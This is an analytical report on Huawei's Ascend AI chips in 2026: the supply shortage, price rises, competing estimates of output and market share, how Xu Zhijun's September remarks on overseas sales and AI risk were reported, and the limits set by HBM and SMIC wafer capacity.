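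HBM costs may not explain why the 950PR's price rose by about a third, since Epoch AI thinks the chip probably uses a cheaper memory. Ordinary memory may have become more expensive too, or Huawei may have charged more because it could. HBM costs may not fully explain the 910C's higher price either, because Huawei built that chip partly with HBM stockpiled in 2024 and 2025. If the cards on sale in September contained that older memory, their higher price reflected what customers would pay, or the cost of replacing the memory, more than what Huawei had paid for it.

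Prices can also understate a shortage if the seller doesn't raise them enough to bring demand down to supply. Huawei raised the price of the 910C and still ran out, so some customers willing to pay the new price presumably went without. The sell-out is therefore better evidence of excess demand than the price increases, though it doesn't show how many cards those customers wanted.

### Liao's estimate of what the labs need

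Liao gave a rough estimate of future demand. He expected China to have six or seven frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models) within about two years, each aiming for models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters, or adjustable weights. He said models had already reached about 5 trillion. Each lab would need a training cluster of around 200,000 to 256,000 cards.

He said that size roughly suits the memory that models of this scale require and fits the electricity supply. Most Chinese data centres draw their power from the national grid, and Liao considered 200,000 cards a fairly conservative estimate of how many the grid could power on a single campus. Xu said at the same session that a cluster of 256,000 cards was already being set up and tested.

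Multiplying it out gives:

- six labs with 200,000 cards each: 1.2 million cards
- seven labs with 200,000 cards each: 1.4 million cards
- seven labs with 256,000 cards each: about 1.8 million cards

At 250,000 yuan each, the cards in the first two cases would cost 300 to 350 billion yuan, or roughly $45 billion to $52 billion. Reuters values China's whole AI chip market at $50 billion. Huawei's 910C SuperPoDs in use by September could hold roughly 384,000 processors, and even the lowest case is about three times that number.

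Liao did not do this multiplication himself, and the result is more an illustration than a forecast. The total depends most on the number of labs. He counted only three or four Chinese companies as already first-rank, and if the others never raise the money for a cluster of this size, the total falls to between 600,000 and 800,000 cards. Some labs may also use other companies' chips, or train abroad on Nvidia's. Liao works for the company that hopes to sell the cards.

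However, Liao's estimate covers only training. A model needs processors for as long as people use it, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may need more of them for inference than for training. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of units before any lab had a full-size cluster of the type Liao described. Total demand over the two years could therefore well exceed a million cards, but his figures cannot show how much of it would go to Huawei.

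### Has Ascend overtaken Nvidia in China?

On 17 September, Xu said that Nvidia's market share was hard to count, but that Ascend "should" have overtaken it on the data Huawei could collect. He gave no percentage, and 虎嗅网 points out that the transcript contains no explanation of how Huawei counted.

Three weeks later, 快科技's *昇腾成市场首选！华为AI加速器比英伟达更受欢迎* (2026) gave a much more exact version, reporting that Ascend's share had reached 50% against 8% for Nvidia. It credited the numbers to research institutions and to data from Huawei's conference. But they match a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein that the Associated Press had published on 29 June, almost three months before the conference. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and predicted that Nvidia would fall to around 8% in 2026 while Huawei grew to about 50%. By the time of the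 October article, this full-year prediction was being reported as a result and credited partly to Huawei.

Checked roughly against Nvidia's accounts, the 8% looks about right or slightly high for the company's legal sales to Chinese data centres. Four quarters of licensed H200 sales at the July ceiling of $890 million would total about $3.6 billion, or 7% of a $50 billion market. The real total is probably lower, because Nvidia was forecasting no such sales for the rest of its financial year. Huawei does not publish the figures needed to check the 50% in the same way.

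Xu was almost certainly right if by market share he meant new chips sold legally in China during 2026, since Nvidia was selling hardly any there. Antonia Hmaidi, who studies semiconductors at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, also told the Associated Press that Huawei now leads the Chinese market.

Nvidia may well remain ahead in the total number of chips installed, because Chinese companies bought its chips for years before the controls tightened and many are presumably still running. Sales figures also exclude smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A count of chips overstates Huawei's share of computing power, because by Epoch AI's figures it takes about two 950DTs to match one H100. If Bernstein was counting chips, the gap between 50% and 8% is wide enough that Huawei would still lead in computing power, but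 in 2025, when Bernstein estimated a tie, Nvidia would have supplied far more.

Overtaking Nvidia in 2026 was easier because Washington had restricted what Nvidia could sell and Beijing had restricted what Chinese companies could buy. Huawei's lead is therefore weak evidence of which chip those companies would have picked in an open market.

### What other Chinese chipmakers supplied

Bernstein forecast that companies other than Huawei and Nvidia would hold about 42% of the 2026 market, up from about 20% the year before, while Huawei's share would grow by ten percentage points. If the forecast is right, much of the business Nvidia lost went to Huawei's smaller competitors, which is consistent with Huawei being unable to fill its own orders.

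ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought chips from several Chinese suppliers. Huawei was the largest, followed by Cambricon and then Iluvatar CoreX, according to Reuters' three sources. In June, Reuters had reported that Iluvatar expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance during the year, mainly for inference to serve the growing number of users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. By September the figure was 100,000. One source said Iluvatar had handed over processors it had set aside for its own use.

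That last detail is stronger evidence of the shortage than the doubling. A chipmaker may double its deliveries because it has expanded production, but it has little reason to give up its own processors unless it cannot make enough new ones. Reuters did not say how ByteDance's suppliers were ranked. If they were ranked by number of chips, Huawei and Cambricon must each have been supplying ByteDance with more than 100,000 a year.

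Cambricon was also preparing a stronger chip, tentatively called the 690, to follow its flagship, the 590. In August, the brokerage Guohai Securities described it as a processor with two dies and 196 gigabytes of HBM, and said mass production had begun early in the year, according to 华尔街见闻. Reuters reported in September that Cambricon had not formally launched the chip. Both reports may be true, because chipmakers often supply large customers before a public launch. By then Cambricon had raised its quoted prices for the 690 by 20% to 30% over two months, and two small rivals, Iluvatar and MetaX, had raised theirs by similar amounts.

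Customers who could not get an Ascend could therefore turn to Cambricon, but it was neither cheaper nor well stocked. Each Cambricon 690 has 196 gigabytes of HBM, over a third more than Huawei's 950DT, so making it uses a lot of the same scarce memory.

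## What Huawei said on 17 September 2026 and how it was reported

Xu talked about overseas sales that day only because journalists asked. He and Liao Heng were meeting international reporters at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai, to explain Peerium, a new computer architecture meant to let up to a million processors work as one machine. Much of the session covered how to connect the processors.

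Huawei's prepared announcements did not cover foreign sales. In its press release, Huawei (2026) introduced Peerium and quoted Xu on "making computing power available everywhere", a slogan that seems inconsistent with what he told reporters. David Wang, another rotating chairman, spoke about new chips and larger systems, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Wang said Huawei had supplied at least 1,000 SuperPoDs to over 370 customers. He did not name the customers or break down the shipments, so his figures do not show whether any of these systems left China.

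### Xu's two answers about foreign customers

One journalist asked whether Huawei planned to bring the Atlas 950 SuperPoD to markets outside China, which markets those would be, how large Huawei's share of the Chinese market was, and what Xu thought of China's push for self-sufficiency in chips. On 30 September, Huawei (2026) published an English summary of the session. In it, Xu replied that Huawei could not satisfy even Chinese demand and therefore had no plans to expand internationally "in a fully-fledged way". He added that several countries, which he did not name, had very strong demand, and that Huawei was doing some testing and providing them with some supply, but "the volume is quite limited".

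Another journalist cited reports that Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C for its sovereign AI project, and asked how Huawei balanced customers at home and abroad. Xu said China came first, with priority for Chinese customers who urgently needed computing power, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻. Abroad, he said, Huawei would serve a small number of customers who could not buy what they needed or who insisted on another option. He thought customers chose Huawei because of geopolitics and because they wanted more than one supplier, and he acknowledged that Ascend still lagged behind its competitors.

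The second answer is more useful to a foreign buyer because it gives a rule for exceptions. A government that wanted an alternative to Nvidia could still qualify, but would have to wait behind Chinese companies. The shorter English version that Huawei sent to news sites left out this exchange and only linked to the full session. Anyone who relied on it learned that a few countries were getting Ascend hardware, but not how Huawei chose them.

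### Differences between the Chinese and English versions

The Chinese and English texts agree on the main point. In both, Xu rules out *full* expansion abroad, which leaves room for expansion on a smaller scale. The differences are in the details:

| Point | Chinese version (translated) | Huawei's English version |
|---|---|---|
| What falls short | Ascend is still far from meeting domestic demand | Huawei lacks the capacity to satisfy demand in China |
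| Who wants it abroad | A small number of countries | Several countries |
| Tests and supply | Huawei "did" testing and supply | Huawei is testing and supplying now |
| Amount | Very small | Quite limited |

The tense could matter most. The Chinese version could mean that Huawei had sent a few test systems abroad and then stopped, while the English version describes deliveries that were still going on. But Chinese verbs do not mark time as English verbs do, and the form Xu used can also describe something that continues. His second answer, in which he said whom Huawei serves abroad, fits continuing deliveries better.

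It is hard to say whether the Chinese or the English version is closer to what reporters heard. 第一财经, a Chinese financial news outlet, published the Chinese version on 6 October and described it as a summary, so somebody had edited it. Huawei's English version came out almost two weeks after the session, but Reuters had already quoted Xu on overseas sales. The Albanian news site Shqipmedia translated that quotation on 21 September in *Lufta e çipave IA/ Huawei kufizon shitjet jashtë Kinës, kërkesa tejkalon prodhimin* (2026). Translated back into English, it matches Huawei's version almost clause for clause, including the opening remark about not having enough capacity even for China. Xu or an interpreter therefore probably spoke the English sentence at the session.

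On 2 October the Chinese technology outlet 芯智讯 published another Chinese text, which is almost certainly a translation of Huawei's English version. It follows the English phrasing throughout, and the word "infrastructure" appears untranslated in the middle of a Chinese sentence. Its agreement with the English version is therefore no extra evidence of what Xu said.

### The SuperPoD and Ascend as a whole

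The journalist asked about one product, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. In the Chinese version, Xu answered about Ascend as a whole. In the English version, he named no product when he described the shortage and the lack of expansion plans, so a reader could easily think he meant only the SuperPoD. His answer on Malaysia makes that reading unlikely, because he applied the same China-first principle to a question about the 910C.

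The 910C had sold out in China, whereas SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing. Huawei could not have exported the SuperPoDs in volume in September even if there had been no Chinese demand.

That also hints at what the few foreign customers were receiving. Xu did not identify the hardware, but it was probably the 910 series, the 950PR or small test systems. He never said that Huawei would keep the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in China. He also did not discuss renting out computing power in either answer, so the cloud service that Huawei opened to overseas customers on 30 November did not contradict him.

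### How the wording changed

The first reports appeared within hours. One Reuters story was mainly about Xu's views on AI risk and said in its last sentence that Huawei could not make enough AI computing equipment for the domestic market. A separate Reuters story covered sales more fully. The Ukrainian technology site Компьютерное Обозрение summarised that second story the same afternoon in *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). The remarks received more coverage when Huawei released its English summary on 30 September. The Register, a British technology site, reported them that day under a headline about Ascend outselling Nvidia in China, and the Russian site ServerNews retold that article in *Глава Huawei* (2026).

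| Date (2026) | Account | What Huawei was doing, in that account | Change from Xu's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Компьютерное Обозрение, citing Reuters | The shortage forces it to limit foreign supplies; no full-scale entry abroad for now | Adds "for now"; leaves out the countries already receiving supplies |
| 21 September | Shqipmedia, citing Reuters | Limiting sales abroad, while still supplying some markets in small amounts | Little, though "limiting" suggests a new restriction |
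| 21 September | Shilov | The headline says it "shelves global AI chip rollout" | Implies that a global rollout existed |
| 2 October | ServerNews, citing The Register | No expansion abroad for now; supplying a limited number of customers | Drops "full" and adds "for now" |
| 10 October | 虎嗅网 | No plan for full expansion abroad for now | Adds "for now" |
| 30 November | 快科技 | No plan for full expansion for now; a few countries get small amounts | Adds "for now" and presents the remarks as recent |

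The most common addition is "for now". Xu used a Chinese word for "at present", but to describe the shortage, not the lack of a plan. The addition is a fair inference, because he gave the shortage as his reason and a shortage can end. But it makes him sound as though he had promised to expand later, which he had not.

Dropping "full" is a bigger change. A South Korean company that read that Huawei planned no expansion abroad would conclude that it could not buy an Ascend system, but it might still ask a distributor if it read that Huawei planned no *full* expansion.

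Shilov's headline made the strongest claim, and the subheading read that AMD and Nvidia "no longer have to worry". Huawei's foreign sales up to then suggest that neither company had lost much business to Ascend outside China. Future competition was a more serious concern for them, and Xu had not ruled it out.

ServerNews also reported that Xu admitted Huawei would probably not threaten Nvidia outside China for some time. He said nothing like that in either of his answers on foreign customers. The remark seems to be a journalist's conclusion that was later attributed to Xu. The conclusion is reasonable, but it should not be treated as a statement by Huawei's chairman.

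The item of 30 November is the least reliable of these accounts. 快科技 wrote that Xu had spoken "recently", although the session had taken place more than ten weeks earlier. It described his evidence on market share as complete internal statistics, when he had cited the data Huawei was able to collect. Xu had also argued that China was better off with less advanced chips of its own than with constant worry about whether somebody would sell it any. 快科技 instead reported him as saying that China's supply chain was already fully under its own control and amply supplied, even though the same article has him explaining that Huawei cannot make enough chips for China.

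The date could also have confused readers. Huawei's overseas cloud service opened the same day, so anyone who took Xu's remarks as new might have thought that Huawei was both expanding overseas and ruling out expansion.

### Did Huawei shelve anything?

To shelve a plan is to put it aside, so the headline is right only if Huawei had planned a global rollout and then stopped or postponed it.

Nothing in Xu's answers suggests that Huawei stopped an announced programme. The closest thing to one was the South Korean launch planned for the fourth quarter, and he did not mention South Korea in either answer. Patrick reported that Huawei had only considered the idea in Latin America, so there was no rollout to stop there. Huawei might have dropped plans privately, but the only public evidence of a cancellation is the headline.

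Postponement is a better description, though not a very good one, because Xu gave neither an original date for a broad expansion nor a new one, so it is hard to say what he had postponed. Huawei clearly still wanted to sell abroad. 芯智讯 reported that when a journalist asked about a meeting expected the following week between the Chinese and American leaders, Xu said that companies hoped to enter the global market and win customers through innovation and products. Компьютерное Обозрение also reported that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, had told staff that AI was the company's main opportunity and that it wanted to build computing infrastructure on Nvidia's scale. If the shortage held Huawei back, more supply should lead to more exports.

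Xu was mostly describing what Huawei already did. In 2025 the company had kept the 910C for Chinese firms and offered foreign buyers small numbers of an older chip, which almost exactly matches his rule of serving China first and a few customers abroad. A headline such as "Huawei to keep overseas AI chip sales small" would have been more accurate.

The idea of a reversal came partly from earlier headlines that had made Huawei's foreign business sound bigger than it was. Below its October article, ServerNews linked to one of its older stories, which was headlined with the news that Huawei had begun global sales of its AI products for data centres. Readers who had believed that headline would naturally take Xu's answer as a retreat. On the morning of the session, The Straits Times had also carried Bloomberg's description of Huawei as advancing its ambition to "compete on the global stage".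 Huawei did have that ambition, but it didn't have enough chips to act on it.

Xu was the first Huawei chairman to give on the record the explanation that an anonymous source had given Bloomberg in 2025. More importantly, he said for the first time that Huawei was supplying some Ascend hardware to other countries. Until then, the only public sign of Ascend hardware in a particular foreign country had been the disputed eight processors in Malaysia. "Supply" may include equipment on loan for tests, and nobody can check the claim without countries, models or quantities. But Huawei had little to gain by inventing it, given the US warning to foreign users of Ascend chips. The word "shelves" therefore suggests nearly the opposite of the main news in his answer, which was that Huawei had begun to supply a few foreign customers.

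Компьютерное Обозрение concluded, much more broadly, that the statements by Huawei's leaders confirmed a final split of the world AI chip market into two isolated halves. Xu's remarks don't support that. He described a company that sells little abroad because it has little to sell, and that would export more if it could.

### Xu's answer on AI risk

At the same session a journalist asked Xu about recent calls from leading American AI companies to slow development. Reuters reported that OpenAI had said that week it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and that executives including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace so that safeguards could catch up.

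Xu said American companies had far more computing power, so perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were. Chinese models were largely open (anyone can download them), which made China's progress easier to see. American developers might therefore see dangers that Chinese developers could not, he said. He concluded that Chinese developers needed to speed up while balancing development against managing risk.

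The versions of this answer differ more than those on overseas sales. Reuters quoted Xu as saying that Chinese developers perhaps "cannot" perceive the risk that Americans do. In both published summaries he made a weaker claim, that people in China may not feel the risk as strongly. The reason for speeding up also differs. In English, Xu says Chinese developers should go faster to reach a level where "they could also feel the risks", which sounds as if finding the danger were the purpose. The New York Post presented it that way, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*. In the Chinese text in 华尔街见闻, Xu says that China still has to quicken its pace, and that once it can really feel such risks it may come to share the Americans' view. There he presents feeling the risk as something that may happen along the way, not as a reason to hurry.

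In the Chinese version, a country that is behind will keep trying to catch up and may change its mind later. This is easier to defend than going faster to discover a danger, which is an odd policy if the danger comes from going fast. But the Chinese version still leaves open whether the country would change its mind in time.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, agreed with part of the argument. She told the Wall Street Journal that AI was advancing faster in the United States, so people at American labs "may see more dangerous things than people in Chinese labs". Stan correctly presented this as support for Xu's premise, but it does not follow that Chinese labs should speed up. Her remark is equally compatible with the opposite advice, because if American labs are the first to run into dangerous behaviour, Chinese labs could learn from their reports and prepare before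 their own models reach the same level.

How well that would work depends on what the American companies publish. Xu's point that outsiders do not know how far those companies have got is a real objection, because a lab cannot prepare for a problem that nobody has told it about. The regular disclosures OpenAI has promised would partly answer this objection. A warning may also look self-serving if it comes from a competitor who is ahead and asks everyone to slow down. On the day of Xu's remarks, the American congressman Ro Khanna asked Chinese labs to help pace development at the frontier, and they could have seen his request as self-serving too.

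Xu did not say how developers should manage the risk as they sped up. Reuters described the Chinese government's security assessments and mandatory standards, including a national standard then in draft for the safety of AI agents, which are systems that plan tasks and use software with little supervision. Huawei expected as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035 and called agent security a crucial technology.

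Huawei also sells the hardware that faster development would require, so Xu had a commercial reason to give the answer he did. But greater enthusiasm among Chinese labs would not have helped Huawei sell many more chips in the short run, because it could not fill the orders it already had. Xu said American labs could see further because they had more computing power. Chinese labs could not close that gap just by deciding to move faster.

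## How many Ascend chips can be made, and when supply may grow

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend processors it makes. In September 2026 Xu said only that the company would supply as many of the 950 as it could produce, and that he wanted the supply chain to expand faster, according to the transcript in 华尔街见闻. Outside estimates for 2025, based on wafers, memory, sales and leaked plans, differ by a factor of four.

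### Estimates for 2025 to 2027

The lowest estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, who told a congressional committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, called the reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark" and forecast 805,000 processors, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, but its estimate isn't really independent because it uses some of SemiAnalysis's supply figures.

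Part of the gap may come from what each side counted. If Kessler meant chips that China could make from its own parts, he would have left out the Taiwanese dies and Korean memory that went into many of the 805,000. But Huawei's sales also suggest that 200,000 was too low. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, the company took in $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. If it sold 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 each, almost three times the price of a 910C card at the start of 2026. At the 910C price, $7.5 billion would buy about 560,000 cards. This estimate is rough because the revenue may include servers and some of the chips were cheaper 910Bs.

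For 2026, the first figures came from a leaked plan. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei intended to roughly double its output of the 910C, in a story republished as Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The targets were 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, according to KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*. Anyone who reads "1.6 million dies" as 1.6 million chips gets twice the right answer, because a 910C contains two dies. The plan was enough for 800,000 two-die processors at most. (One card counts as one processor.)

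| Year | Estimate | Source and date | Method | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At most 200,000 | US Commerce Department, June 2025 | Official assessment, no published method | "Chips" |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Model of die and memory supply | Processors |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI, mid-2026 | Model of die and memory supply | Processors |
| 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all | KrASIA, September 2025 | Sources familiar with Huawei's plan | Processors; dies |
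| 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | What CXMT's memory alone would support | Processors |
| 2026 | 750,000 950PRs | Tom's Hardware, mid-2026 | Huawei's reported target | Processors |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, mid-2026 | Memory supply, added up source by source | Processors |
| 2027 | 80,000 a month | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Forecast of SMIC's advanced capacity, for all customers | Wafers |

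The estimates for 2026 range from 250,000 to 1.5 million, but much of the gap comes from counting different chips. Epoch AI's 1.5 million includes 750,000 950PRs with slower memory, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 950DTs. Of those 950DTs, 240,000 would use Chinese HBM and 80,000 smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated how many processors China could equip with its own HBM, and their 250,000 to 300,000 is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. They also considered slower memory, which Huawei went on to use in the 950PR, but thought it unsuitable for leading models.

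Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026. The report gives the total some support, though Huawei's figure is a plan and not a count of finished chips.

### How to calculate output

A factory can finish a processor only if it has both the dies and the memory for it, so output depends on whichever runs out first:

N = P × min(W × d × Y ÷ k, H ÷ s)

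W is the number of wafers per year, d the number of dies that fit on each wafer, Y the yield, and k the number of logic dies in each processor. H is the number of HBM stacks available, and s is the number of stacks in each processor. P is the share of assembled packages that work.

For the 950DT, the inputs could be:

- **W = 72,000.** Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026. Suppose the 950DT gets a tenth of them.
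- **d = 176 and k = 2.** The processor has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each.
- **Y = 35%.** Epoch AI illustrates yield with Huawei's Kirin phone chip, assuming that 70% of its dies, at 137 square millimetres each, work. This implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that density 35% of the larger Ascend dies would work.
- **H = 1.5 million.** Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output.
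- **s = 4 and P = 80%.** Both come from Epoch AI, which uses the 80% for the 910C.

The wafers yield about 4.4 million good dies, enough for 2.2 million processors. There is only enough memory for 375,000 processors, which leaves most of the dies without any. After packaging losses, Huawei has 300,000 finished 950DTs.

| Case | Dies are enough for | HBM is enough for | Finished processors | What runs out first |
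|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.2 million | 375,000 | 300,000 | HBM |
| Yield halved | 1.1 million | 375,000 | 300,000 | HBM |
| Yield doubled | 4.4 million | 375,000 | 300,000 | HBM |
| HBM doubled | 2.2 million | 750,000 | 600,000 | HBM |
| Eight times the HBM | 2.2 million | 3 million | 1.8 million | Dies |
| Eight times the HBM, yield halved | 1.1 million | 3 million | 900,000 | Dies |

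With these inputs, HBM supply limits how many 950DTs Huawei can make. Doubling it would double output, and dies would become the limit only if Huawei had about six times as much HBM. Yield could fall to about 6% before it reduced output.

The one-tenth share of SMIC's wafers is the least reliable input, but the result hardly depends on it, because 375,000 processors need only about 1,000 wafers a month. Packaging is a bigger uncertainty because the formula accounts for packages that fail but not for a shortage of packaging machines. Epoch AI says its own figures would be upper bounds if packaging or logic dies ran out before HBM.

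The 950PR has the same dies as the 950DT but probably uses a more plentiful memory than HBM. Dies could therefore run out before memory, in which case a better yield at SMIC would mean more chips.

### Memory for the 950DT and the last of the 910Cs

Huawei avoided this shortage in 2025 by using foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The US government announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They put the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

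Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. Huawei would have used about 7.6 million of them to build some 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with a fifth of the packages failing. That would have left 2.8 million at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. Huawei probably also used some smuggled memory in place of the stockpile during 2025, which would have left enough for another 150,000 910Cs.

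That gives the 430,000 910Cs estimated for 2026, after which the stockpile is gone. The 910C sold out in China at the end of August. The timing roughly fits Huawei running short of parts it could not replace, but high demand alone could also explain the sellout.

Supply of the 950DT depends on new HBM, either Chinese or smuggled, because Huawei's stockpile was mostly an older generation in 16-gigabyte stacks. Even the smaller version of the chip needs four faster stacks of 24 gigabytes each.

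Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM could supply 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but calls the figure speculative. It bases the estimate on unusual revenue at two distributors that allegedly smuggle HBM, and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought both distributors had already stopped smuggling it.

China's domestic HBM supply depends mainly on how quickly CXMT converts ordinary memory lines to HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures. Most of the 2026 increase comes too late for chips finished that year, because CXMT is projected to reach 30,000 only in December and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished processor. Accounting for the gradual increase and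 the five-month delay cuts the estimate of 2026 chip output from domestic HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others make more chips of their own. XMC, a smaller memory maker, adds supply equal to about a tenth of CXMT's output.

Early buyers may also get less memory per chip. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes. Epoch AI expects the 2026 chips to have 96, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing stacks of eight memory dies than stacks of twelve.

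Even this modest supply may not have arrived on time. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Tom's Hardware had earlier described that memory as jointly developed with CXMT. The 240,000 950DTs in the estimate would need about 1.2 million Chinese stacks. That could still be too few to count as "volume", since Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can give Huawei, by Epoch AI's figures. But if Downing meant that production had barely begun, either Huawei made far fewer 950DTs in 2026 than estimated or their memory came from somewhere else.

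### SMIC's wafers and Huawei's phones

Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. But on 29 September 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu told reporters that "advanced semiconductor capacity remains very limited in China" and that Ascend chips drew on the same capacity as phone chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

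Yu was answering a journalist's question about how Huawei divides advanced chips between phones and AI. He said the company had a plan for its needs, including phones, and that capacity was tight but could broadly meet current phone shipments, 虎嗅网 reports. He did not say which business gets priority when there aren't enough chips for both. Nor did he say that phones had taken wafers from Ascend, although with shared production lines each wafer can go to only one of them.

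If SMIC had to make every die for the 1.5 million processors of 2026, it would need about 8,400 wafers a month at the yields in the worked example. More than half would go to the 910C, although it accounts for less than a third of the processors, because so few of its large dies work. The true number is lower because Huawei also had dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in violation of US export controls, and expected the stock to run out by about June 2026.

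Phones need a similar amount. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. That is a little over 30 million a year. A wafer holds about 516 dies the size of the Kirin in the yield example, and about 360 of them would work. At that yield, the Kirin chips would take over 7,000 wafers a month.

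Together, Ascend and Kirin would use about 16,000 wafers a month. Whether that is a lot depends on whose estimate of SMIC is right:

- Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 for processes of 7 nanometres and below, and called this conservative. Huawei would need about a quarter of that.
- Tom's Hardware says SMIC wants to raise its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. The starting point was therefore about 20,000, and Huawei would need four-fifths of that.

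SMIC has presumably expanded since it set that goal, but probably not to 60,000. Tom's Hardware puts its total capacity at 22 nanometres and below at 50,000 to 60,000 or somewhat more in 2026, and some of that must be for older processes. Other customers also want the same lines. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC could give it more wafers only by rebalancing its commitments to other customers. Yu's complaint is easy to believe if capacity is nearer to the lower figure.

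He and the analysts may both be right, because they could be talking about different chips. HBM limits the 950DT, while wafers could well limit the 950PR, the version Huawei was selling in September. When a journalist asked Xu which step held production back, he named none and said that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the world's.

Huawei could make more 950PRs by diverting wafers from phone chips. One wafer yields either about 360 Kirin chips or, after packaging losses, about 25 Ascend 950s. Diverting a tenth of the phone wafers would therefore be enough for more than 200,000 additional 950PRs a year, if Huawei could find memory for them, but the company would make about 3 million fewer phones. It would not increase production of the 950DT, which is limited by the supply of HBM.

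Huawei has no obvious financial reason to switch wafers from phone chips to Ascend chips. The chips from one wafer go into phones worth about $226,000, based on AsiaOne's figure of $628 for the average price of a Huawei phone. If the wafer were used for twenty-five 950PR cards instead, they would bring in roughly $300,000 at September's quoted price. These figures are sales, not profits, and a phone contains many other expensive parts, but the difference isn't large enough to make Huawei give up phone customers it spent years winning back. Its phone shipments in China rose 13% in the first eight months of 2026 while the market shrank by 7%.

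Phones may also need more wafers in future. Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, uses LogicFolding, which stacks circuits in layers, and Yu said more phones would use it. If both layers were full-size dies with a 70% yield, and Huawei could not test them before stacking, only about half the pairs would work. Each working chip would then take almost three times as much silicon as an unstacked one. The real increase is probably smaller, since Epoch AI says Huawei folds only the most critical parts. Ascend chips won't use LogicFolding until 2030, so until then it will use more wafers without improving Huawei's AI chips.

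Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants, whose ownership is unclear, and that they could eventually outproduce SMIC's comparable lines. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that this might happen as early as 2026, and estimated that Huawei had bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools. But the shortage Xu described in September suggests that the new plants were not yet adding much supply.

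### The release schedule

| Chip | Timing given in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | On sale, in small volume |
| Ascend 950DT | SuperPoDs in testing; volume supply in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 |

Xu's remark that not many 950PRs had reached the market seems to conflict with a target of 750,000 for the year. Huawei had planned full-scale shipments for the second half, so it may have expected to ship most of the chips after September. Xu may also have meant that supply was small relative to demand, which could be true even of several hundred thousand chips.

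The timing of the 950DT matters more for the 2026 total. The estimate of 1.5 million processors includes 320,000 of them, but if volume supply began only around the turn of the year, many will have reached customers in 2027. Huawei's revenue forecast also suggests a lower total. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders it already had. At the card prices of early 2026, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.4 billion, which exceeds the forecast without any 950DTs. Large customers may pay less than the quoted prices, so this isn't conclusive, but about 1.2 million delivered processors looks more likely for 2026 than 1.5 million.

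#### Commercial use and testing

Huawei said on 17 September that its 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale, according to 虎嗅网. These were probably 950PR systems, since those with the 950DT were still in testing. The number in use could also be fairly small, because the Chinese phrase for "commercial use at scale" is a stock telecom term that usually means a product is past its trials. Huawei's smaller 950 systems can have as few as eight processors, so even a long list of customers would not prove that it had delivered many chips.

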